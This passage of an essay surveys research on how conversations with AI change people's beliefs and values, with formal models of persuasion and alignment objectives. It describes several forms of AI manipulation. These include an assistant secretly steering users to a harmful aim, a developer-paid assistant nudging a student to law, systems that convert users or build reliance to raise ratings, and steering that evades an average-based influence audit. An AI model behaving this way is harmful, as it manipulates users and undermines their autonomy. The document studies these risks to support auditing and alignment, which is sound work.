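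Reversibility is a third possible standard. Paul points out that people cannot always undo an experience's effect by undoing the choice. Even if the student is free to leave whenever she likes, after two years she may no longer want the life she could go back to. She may also never face an obvious moment of decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can change people through a series of small steps, none of which is transformative on its own. Friday dinners could change the student in the same way.

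Requiring the change itself to be reversible would also rule out a good education, since nobody can undo having understood something. A more reasonable requirement is that she can still leave without losing more than she can bear. That means she keeps her money, her place on her course and her friends outside the community. These protect her if she comes to regret joining, but if she never does, they do not show that the community was right to change her.

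Finally, she could hear from people who disagree with the community. Suppose 100 students joined in recent years. Of the 60 who stayed, 54 are glad they joined, and of the 40 who left, 4 are. If she talks only to current members, she will hear that 90% are glad, but the figure for everyone who joined is 58%. Her own chance of being glad may differ from 58%, because she may not resemble the average recruit. Former members can also tell her how they judge the community's values from outside, after having lived by them.

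Hearing from critics works best before she has committed herself, because a convert may already have learned a reply to every objection. It isn't neutral, though, because someone has to choose the critics, and a university that teaches her to weigh rival views also teaches her to value doing so.

### Judging the outcome and judging the process

The weighted average and the question of whether she is glad are outcome standards, which judge a message by the life it leads to. A process standard judges how the message works on her. Akhlaghi's *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* defends one for people who want to stop someone from making a transformative choice. He argues that they cannot rely on her best interests or expected utility, because nobody can know these before she chooses. He proposes that she has a right to find out for herself who she will become, which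 others must respect unless something outweighs it.

Akhlaghi argues that even rational persuasion can violate this right if it comes too early or too forcefully, or if the speaker claims to know what the experience would be like for her. He discusses attempts to prevent a choice, but the same faults seem just as serious when a recruiter encourages one. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, accept that he has an important point but argue that the new right obscures it. The right is also hard to apply to a change that happens over months of dinners, with no single choice to protect.

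A process standard cannot be enough on its own, because a patient and honest recruiter for a violent movement might satisfy it completely. Akhlaghi deals with such cases by letting the wrongness of killing outweigh the right in question, which makes the standard depend partly on an outcome.

Suppose the student asks her tutor whether she should join the group. Whether he calls it a community or a sect, the word would influence her. Saying that it is her decision might sound like permission, and refusing to answer might sound like disapproval. Under outcome standards, he should warn her about anything that would be bad for her whichever values she ended up with, such as debt or violence. He should also warn her if members tend to end up like the unhappy parent, preferring their new life but valuing it much less than they used to value their old one. If the answer depends on whether she comes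 to love prayer, these standards give no recommendation until someone sets the weights.

The tutor might instead steer the student towards whatever she would choose after careful thought. Pettigrew finds this acceptable even for a government, provided there is strong evidence of what the person would choose. He objects to steering people towards ends they would not have set for themselves, because that lets a powerful body shape what they want. The tutor could look at what similar students decided after thinking it over. But if their conclusions depended on whom they talked to first, as the price someone will pay can depend on an anchor, there may be no fact about what she would choose.

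Process standards give him more guidance here. He can explain why some people say "community" and others say "sect", tell her what he thinks and how little he knows about living there, and suggest that she meet former members before she gives anything up. He can also give her time to disagree, and advise her less as she becomes better able to judge for herself. He could check his methods by asking whether he would object if the recruiter used them on her. If he would, he needs a reason for using them himself that does not assume she will later agree with him.

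## What do conversations with AI systems change in people?

The student could also put her question to an AI chatbot, as many people now do with personal decisions. Most experiments on these conversations have measured factual beliefs, such as whether a conspiracy took place, or policy attitudes, meaning how strongly someone supports a proposal. Few have measured how much weight people give to each consideration, and even fewer have measured values, the general principles someone applies to many decisions.

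### Persuading people about policies

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI models and several kinds of human persuader affected policy attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

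| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting the models' speed and reply length cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed their advantage over the coached debaters. An earlier, larger study by the same group also found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. In the new experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups.

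However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed AI made 12 claims but did no better than the coached debaters.

Several results suggest that the AI mainly changed beliefs. Participants said they learned less from the slowed AI, and the full-speed AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But this was not Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender cannot falsify evidence. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

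An attitude rating also cannot show whether the claims changed what people believed or what they paid attention to. Someone who hears ten facts about hospital waiting times may learn something, and may also start giving waiting times more weight. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data do not show why messages with more claims are more persuasive.

In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, so people may have given more because they came to think their money would do more good. But participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on every other mechanism in the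 questionnaire, including emotional appeal and help with planning the donation, so the ratings don't show which mechanism raised donations.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. If the conversations had left people caring much more about the charity's work, that should have increased what they gave the second time.

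### Taking the facts out of the conversation

Experiments on conspiracy theories measure factual beliefs, so their results are easier to interpret. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. Later corrections reversed the increases, as we would expect if people had accepted false information. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

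*Just the Facts* (2026) tests which parts of a conversation with an AI reduce belief in conspiracies. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, not detectably less than the standard version did. Halving the length of the AI's replies, which removed about a third of the claims, made no detectable difference, and neither did telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

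Facts also mattered in an experiment on candidate preferences before national elections. According to PsyPost, a conversation lasting about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Removing facts and evidence cut the effect by more than half. A preference for a candidate is usually at least partly derived, so new facts can change it. The effect seen without facts needs another explanation.

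Disclosing an AI's hidden aim and tactics can greatly reduce its influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics, such as flattery, and exposed the AI's hidden incentives. Their belief ratings moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than other participants' did. *Just the Facts* found no such reduction when participants knew only that the AI meant to persuade them. An argument backed by evidence can still be good when the speaker wants to persuade, but flattery loses much of its force once the listener recognises it. The interface also pointed out tactics in individual messages, which a general warning does not do.

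*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. An AI may therefore have more influence partly because people bring fewer of their own considerations into the conversation. The experiments measured opinions, so the results could reflect changes in beliefs about exercise, in the weights people gave to its benefits, or in both.

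### Small effects and null results

The strongest evidence against large effects in everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

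The eight weeks of covert argument moved policy attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (1 percentage point on a two-option question), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (21 points). Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies.

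The covert chatbot could argue only when people raised the topic, and they may not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The small effect therefore doesn't show that covert argument would fail on topics people bring up every day, such as a relationship. Participants also already had a view on the policy, unlike the student with her religious community.

AI may also weaken people's political views more easily than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on topics such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. People's confidence in a policy view can depend both on what they believe about the facts and on what they care about most, so this measure does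 not separate beliefs from preferences either.

Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also found no effect on behaviour. Participants decided how to donate real money after discussing the decision with an AI, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. The AI advisers gave more facts and reasons than the human ones, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ on average between the groups. Unlike a fundraiser, who pushes everyone to give more, advisers may push some people to give more and others to give less, so the average can hide their influence.

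Argyle and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring a value. Their AI messages changed policy attitudes and support for candidates, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on "democratic reciprocity", which concerns how people treat their political opponents. So changing people's views on a policy may not change their broader attitudes. Tailored or interactive messages had little more effect than a single generic message.

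An AI can also shift opinions without being told to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations with AI and measured opinions on a scale from "not far enough" to "too far". An AI with no instruction to push either way moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", about as much as an AI arguing for "too far" moved them the other way. An experiment whose only control is a supposedly neutral AI discussing the same topic could therefore misjudge how far the persuasive AI moved people.

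### Action without a change of attitude

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to encourage people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Participants also rated their support for the petition, so the researchers could compare changes in policy attitudes with changes in behaviour.

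The versions of the AI that changed attitudes the most did not get the most people to sign. How much participants said they had learned was strongly related to changes in attitude but not to signing. In the second experiment, an AI that focused on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when to act or asking for small commitments first. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between attitudes and signing.

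Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. The AI may have led many supporters to act on a preference they already held. The standard model cannot represent this effect, because its receiver always does what she prefers. Some participants may also have signed to avoid the discomfort of refusing, which the householders avoided by staying away when they knew a fundraiser was coming.

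Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in actions more directly. They randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to learn the past inflation rate, talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, do both, or do neither. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

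Gorodnichenko and Heil's explanation is that many households don't know what to do about inflation even when they expect it. If so, the advice changed people's beliefs about which action would serve their existing goals, though an observer who saw only their spending might think they had come to prefer thrift. The experiment shows that the advice did not work mainly by changing beliefs about inflation, but it does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

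### Handing judgement to an assistant

Some decisions depend less on missing facts than on how someone weighs reasons she already has. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the specialists did not know about the coin flip.

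The specialists followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation (17 percentage points), which was not statistically significant. More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

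Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing weights, because the evidence supported either option. But the specialists may have accepted the agent's choices to save effort, without changing how they would weigh the same considerations elsewhere. Giving them a similar decision a month later without the agent would help to show whether their weights had changed.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people hand over judgements about their own lives in ordinary conversations with AI. They used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which they define as users delegating moral judgements and their understanding of values to the AI. At the severe level, a user systematically relies on the AI to decide what is right. They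 count a judgement as actually distorted if it is not true to the person's own values.

They illustrate this with someone considering a development that would clear a forest. An AI might give her false information about the wildlife. Or it might pressure her into putting economic needs ahead of protecting the environment, even though she has the facts right. The second case resembles that of the letting agent who changed how much the journey mattered to the man choosing a flat.

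Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, nearly all users were asking for moral verdicts, often about other people or about whether they had acted well. Few pushed back against the answers. Counting all kinds of potential distortion, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

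Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where a user's value judgement had clearly become distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because they could detect it only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed might be pleased with the result and never express regret. The researchers did find users who regretted sending messages the AI had written, sometimes saying that the words did not feel like their own.

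In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements. They did so less often when there were signs that a value judgement had actually become distorted, partly because those signs often included regret. These ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how users would have rated a reply that left the judgement to them.

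Developers use ratings like these to train preference models, which predict which replies people will like and help to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model favoured replies that took over a user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts likely to attract such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to choose the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from more answers did not reduce the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, or substantially increase it. So on these prompts, training with this model would probably neither correct the problem nor make it much worse.

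### Separating beliefs, weights and values

Researchers could tell these changes apart by asking people to rate the same policy with its effects fixed. Suppose a woman rates a congestion charge at 50 out of 100. She expects it to cut traffic by 10%, and her rating is 40 points plus 1 for each percentage point of that cut. After talking to an AI, she rates the charge at 60. She may now expect a 20% cut, she may still expect 10% but count each percentage point twice as much, or she may find the charge 10 points more attractive regardless of its effect on traffic. To find out which, the researchers can ask her to rate two hypothetical charges, one certain to cut traffic by 10% and the other by 20%.

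| What the conversation changed | Rating of the actual proposal | Rating if the cut is 10% | Rating if the cut is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Her belief about traffic | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| The weight she gives to traffic | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Something unrelated to traffic | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The last row could still reflect a belief the researcher did not ask about, such as how the council would spend the money. Researchers could narrow this down by randomly assigning people to receive a plain list of the facts, a conversation that emphasises certain considerations without new facts, both, or neither. Conlon's results suggest that even a list of facts may change what people pay attention to, so each group would also need to rate the hypothetical charges.

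A change in weights could still be temporary or limited to one policy. To find out whether someone's values had changed, researchers would need to measure her trade-offs in several unrelated decisions before the conversations, soon afterwards and months later. They could also correct any false claims and tell her what the AI had been trying to do, then see whether the change remained. If she still gave clean air more weight when choosing where to live or how to travel, a change in values would be a better explanation than a remembered argument about the congestion charge.

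Existing studies answer only part of this question. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance, but someone can change her stance on one case without changing her general principles. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes Kirk and colleagues' long-running randomised trial of chatbots that sought a relationship with their users to different degrees. Its outcomes included users' wellbeing and how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot, but these do not show whether users' values changed.

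The people whose values are most open to change would be the hardest to study ethically. An experimenter would have to spend months trying to influence what they cared about, and might not be able to reverse the effect. A safer design would randomly assign people to assistants already in ordinary use, some of which give moral verdicts readily while others ask users what matters to them. Participants would still have to know beforehand that the study was about whether their values might change, which could make them more careful.

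## Can information design describe an assistant talking to someone still forming their values?

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant whether she should become a lawyer or a teacher. She cares about security and meaning, which she weights w and 1 − w. Law scores 8 for security and 4 for meaning, and teaching scores 5 and 8. Law is worth 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w to her, and teaching is worth 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w. She prefers law when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. She knows all four scores, so only w is unsettled.

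### How often an assistant could bring her to law

Suppose first that w is a fixed fact about her that she is discovering, and that she initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her estimate of w is then 0.5. She expects teaching to be worth 6.5 and law 6, so she leans towards teaching. Assume also that a law school pays the assistant's developer to steer students to the school, and that the assistant already knows w.

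The assistant's best signal is to say "teaching" if w is below 1/7 and "law" otherwise. When she hears "law", she learns only that w lies between 1/7 and 1. Her estimate rises to the midpoint, 4/7, which is just high enough for her to follow the advice. She therefore chooses law 6/7 of the time, or about 86%. If the assistant also said "law" for some values below 1/7, her estimate would drop below 4/7 and she would choose teaching. As with the judge, she loses nothing on average, because the advice leaves her expected value at 6.5. If the assistant told her w, she would choose law 3/7 of the time and her expected value would be 7.14.

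Now suppose there is no such fact. She starts with w at 0.5, and conversation can change it. The assistant talks about rent, pensions and redundancies, all of which she already knew about, until w reaches 0.6. Law is now worth 6.4 to her and teaching 6.2, so she chooses law. The same talk would lead every student like her to choose law.

The gap arises because Bayes plausibility requires her possible estimates of w to average 0.5, while changed weights don't have to average to their starting value. The difference between 86% and 100% also understates the assistant's extra power in the second case. If she knew from the start that w was at most 0.5, no evidence about w could lead her to choose law, but the talk still could.

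An auditor could use the 6/7 limit to test the choices of many students, but not the choice of a single student. If the prior is right and well over 857 of 1,000 such students choose law, something other than accurate learning has happened.

### Which parts of the model fit

For a woman considering a teaching career, the state includes salaries, working hours and the share of teachers who quit. It can also include facts about the receiver, such as her taste for a noisy classroom, if she already has one. But how much security should count in her life may not be a fact about either the job or her.

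The model also requires her to have a prior. A student who has never thought about whether work should be meaningful has no probabilities for the assistant to update, and the assistant may be the first to raise the idea. Dütting and colleagues let a sender's words set the prior but keep the receiver's payoffs fixed, so their model covers only the first version of the example.

The assumption that the sender can commit also fits poorly. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that language models cannot commit to a signalling rule that outsiders have verified, and that the models speak after seeing the relevant facts. The researchers therefore prefer a model of cheap talk, in which the sender's message doesn't bind him or directly affect his payoff. In that model, a sender who wants the receiver to overestimate a number should reveal only a rough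 range for it, and a rougher one as his bias grows.

Eight language models played the sender in this game. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory's most informative outcome. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. This is encouraging for plain factual questions, but the game always had a true number to report.

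In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader explains its own information structure during the conversation, but the student could not check such an explanation. A developer can come closer to real commitment, because training largely fixes how a model tends to respond, and outsiders can estimate the model's response rule by asking it the same question many times. But the student sees only one conversation, and the developer can later replace the model. A sender who cannot commit never does better than one who can, so 6/7 remains the upper limit for an assistant that works only through accurate learning.

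The sender's aim is less clear than the prosecutor's. Most assistants have no stake in whether she teaches, and their aim comes from training. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically train on preferences users express after single interactions, when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. Over time, users came to like models that were more functional. An assistant trained this way may aim for the user's immediate approval.

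A user can sometimes correct the sender's aim. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users of an engagement-maximising algorithm who tend to spend longer on tempting content than they would like. Those who plan far enough ahead refuse some of this content and so teach the algorithm what they really want. The rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan. But the model assumes that each user's interests stay fixed during a session, and the student doesn't yet know what she would be steering the assistant towards.

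### Why satisfying her could mean changing her

The model fails outright in its treatment of the receiver's utility function, and this matters even if nobody pays the developer. Suppose the assistant's reward is how satisfied the student will be with her career, judged by whatever weights she has at that time.

| Weight on security (w) | Her choice | How satisfied she is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Teaching | 8 |
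| 0.5 | Teaching | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | Law | 6.4 |
| 1 | Law | 8 |

Moving her to 0.6 would slightly lower this assistant's reward. It gets the most reward by making her care about only one thing. The reward is the same whether she becomes a teacher who cares only about meaning or a lawyer who cares only about money, since both are easier to satisfy than someone who wants some of each. By her original weights, the law career is worth only 6. Comparing satisfaction across different weights is philosophically doubtful, but a developer who trains on users' ratings does it anyway.

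*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a similar risk "preference laundering". Over many interactions, a system's own objectives become part of what its user wants, and the system can then appear to be serving her wishes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of the problem. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, a new state s′ follows with some probability, and the agent gets a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action affects both:

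T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where T is the probability of the new pair. The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good by one θ and bad by another. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every θ the person could reach.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is then worth 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it has at least three steps. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him such content, and afterwards he would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers could describe a system that gets Bob to take up exercise, which many people would approve of. The mathematics alone therefore cannot identify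 the right objective.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to change her early if she then rates everything higher |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging the whole period | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can hold her to values she would have outgrown, or lead her into a life she comes to dislike |
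| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays, and the AI is less capable |
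| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could reach, each comparing the policy with inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

An AI that optimizes for a person's initial reward gains nothing by making her easier to please, so this objective looks the safest for someone with settled values. But Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet and would hate it once he was one. An AI that served his initial wishes would keep him writing, even at a reward of −10 a step under his new values. For a student with no initial weights, this objective can't rank outcomes at all.

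Standard training from human feedback, in which people compare finished responses, resembles final reward. It can favour a response that flatters the person judging it or hides information from her.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), looks for the best policies among those that no reachable self considers worse than inaction. If the student would otherwise have become a teacher, finding her a better-paid teaching job would qualify, because it raises her security without reducing her meaning. Talking her into law would not qualify, since a self who cared only about meaning would object. Most honest discussions of which career is better would not qualify either.

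Shortening the period over which an AI seeks reward helps only partly. Suppose that converting the student to caring only about meaning takes away 6 points of satisfaction once, because the conversations annoy her, and then adds 1.5 points a year. An assistant that looks three years ahead will not convert her, but one that looks five years ahead will. A short horizon can also lead a system to ignore the harms of influence. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later.

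### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that trying to avoid all influence is hopeless, and object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real cases. They would rather limit how much an AI changes people. Their model separates preferences from beliefs about the world, whereas Carroll and colleagues' θ combines them.

They compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, which represents how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. The influence at time t is the distance between her expected preferences under the two policies:

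Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here θ covers only preferences. An acceptable policy must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period within a budget B and each Δ(t) within a cap δ_max.

Suppose the student's weight would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant, but the assistant raises it by 0.02 a week for five weeks and then leaves it at 0.6. The weekly distances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, for a total of 0.30, and each later week adds another 0.10. A budget of 1 runs out after twelve weeks, even though the assistant stopped raising the weight after five. The total depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, so any permanent change eventually uses up a fixed budget.

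The cap has a similar quirk. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits her distance from the baseline at every moment. With a cap of 0.05, the assistant could never move her past 0.55, whereas a speed limit of 0.02 a week would let it move her to 0.6 in five weeks.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares average preferences. Suppose the assistant picks seven in every eight students at random and moves their weight to 4/7, then moves the eighth student's weight to 0. The average is 7/8 × 4/7 = 0.5, which equals the baseline, so the measured influence is zero, yet 87.5% of students now choose law (if ties go to law). With a budget of zero, the formula requires only that the changed weights average to the baseline, just as Bayes plausibility requires of beliefs. Comparing the full distribution of students' weights would detect this steering.

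Any such budget also depends on the baseline. If the student had not asked the assistant, she might have asked her father, a lawyer, who would have moved her weight to 0.7. Relative to that baseline, an assistant that leaves her at 0.5 has an influence of 0.2, and one that repeats her father's advice has none. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, but leave the choice open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

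Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty, since several of their objectives need a "do nothing" policy. Refusing to answer a student's direct question is still a response that may influence her. Researchers could estimate one baseline by randomly giving some students no assistant, but this will get harder as more of those students' friends and teachers use assistants.

Kanwal and Tran also propose that the AI must not, on average, reduce the accuracy of the beliefs that someone's preferences depend on. This condition is closer to information design, but it does not restrict the talk about rent and pensions, which does not change the student's beliefs. Another of their conditions uses her final preferences to evaluate the whole period, so it has the self-endorsement problem.

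### Influence without a push

An assistant can also affect someone's values by reflecting her old ones back to her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds on Kanwal and Tran's ideas to study how values evolve within groups. In its model, each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it at a rate λ. The assistant's behaviour pulls V towards M with strength α, while the user's experience pulls V towards E, the values that best suit her circumstances.

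Suppose E rises by 0.01 a month as jobs become less secure, experience closes a tenth of the gap between V and E each month, and λ is 0.1. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the update rules imply a steady gap between her values and her circumstances of

E − V = (0.01/0.1) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, she lags by 0.1. With α at 0.2, she lags by 0.3, because the assistant keeps presenting her with a slightly outdated version of herself. Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme version of this lag value lock-in, and find that an assistant with a fixed pull makes it more likely than one that adapts. Their model assumes that some values fit each environment best, which many people would dispute. But the lag shows that an assistant with no agenda can have a large influence compared with having no assistant.

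*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies how much people rely on advice and leaves changes in what they want to future work. In the model, reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, the AI can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Users who rely on the AI more also rate it more highly.

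In his example, building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, and the AI discounts each round's approval by 5% relative to the one before. The gains take 15 later rounds to outweigh the initial loss. The best policy is therefore to always give the helpful answer in conversations of 15 rounds, but not in conversations of 16. A safety check at launch cannot rule this out, because reliance grows afterwards. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much control the person loses, and wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its reason to build reliance, but neither undoes steering that has already happened.

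A similar argument applies to the student's weight. If an assistant needs many conversations to change what she wants and many more to benefit from the change, it has more reason to try when it remembers her for years than when it forgets her each evening. But wiping its memory would also make it worse at noticing that her interests had changed.

### Where information design still helps

Much of a question about values is factual. Suppose the student's weight is 0.5 and she is unsure about two of the scores. Law's security score is equally likely to be 6 or 10, and teaching's is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If law scores 10, it is worth 7 to her and she should switch from teaching, which she expects to be worth 6.5. Learning law's score is therefore worth 0.5 × (7 − 6.5) = 0.25. Learning the score for teaching is worth nothing, because she would expect teaching to be at least as good as law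 either way. An assistant that can tell her only one of the two scores should tell her law's.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops this idea for AI systems that can disclose information in only a limited number of cases. The best policy is to disclose it where doing so most reduces a person's expected loss from bad decisions. Calculating that reduction requires a fixed measure of loss, but the student's measure could change. If she came to care only about meaning, neither fact would be worth anything to her.

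Information design can also help auditors detect selective disclosure. They could write test conversations for students with known weights, vary the facts available to the assistant, and check whether it reports law's security score as readily when the score is 6 as when it is 10. If the assistant reports only favorable facts, its silence is part of its signal, and the auditors can calculate how far this selective reporting would mislead someone who infers nothing from the silence.

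Auditors cannot assume that a plain factual message is neutral. *TourMart* (2026), a tool for checking whether AI travel agents steer customers towards offers that earn commission, uses language models as stand-ins for the customers. In some settings, a stand-in based on Llama accepted every offer that came with supposedly neutral factual text. Auditors therefore need to compare how the original message and a factual version affect the same customer. Real people may react differently.

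The other good use of the standard model is to describe how people discover tastes they already have. If the student wonders whether she would enjoy teaching, the assistant can suggest a week in a classroom, and the model can describe what she learns. The model can also describe how an assistant might mislead her by recommending only the easiest school in town.

One sentence can affect both what a student believes and what she wants. "Most lawyers own a home by 35" may inform her about law, remind her that she wants a home, and help to make her want one. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses Bayesian persuasion to evaluate how well language models change opinions, with a receiver who acts on her beliefs about the state. If an opinion also depends on the weights people give to different goals, a model can score well on this kind of benchmark by changing what people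 care about rather than by using information well. An evaluator would need to measure the weights separately, with the facts held fixed.

### Developers' rules and European law

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let anyone use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions, including by working to understand their goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate.

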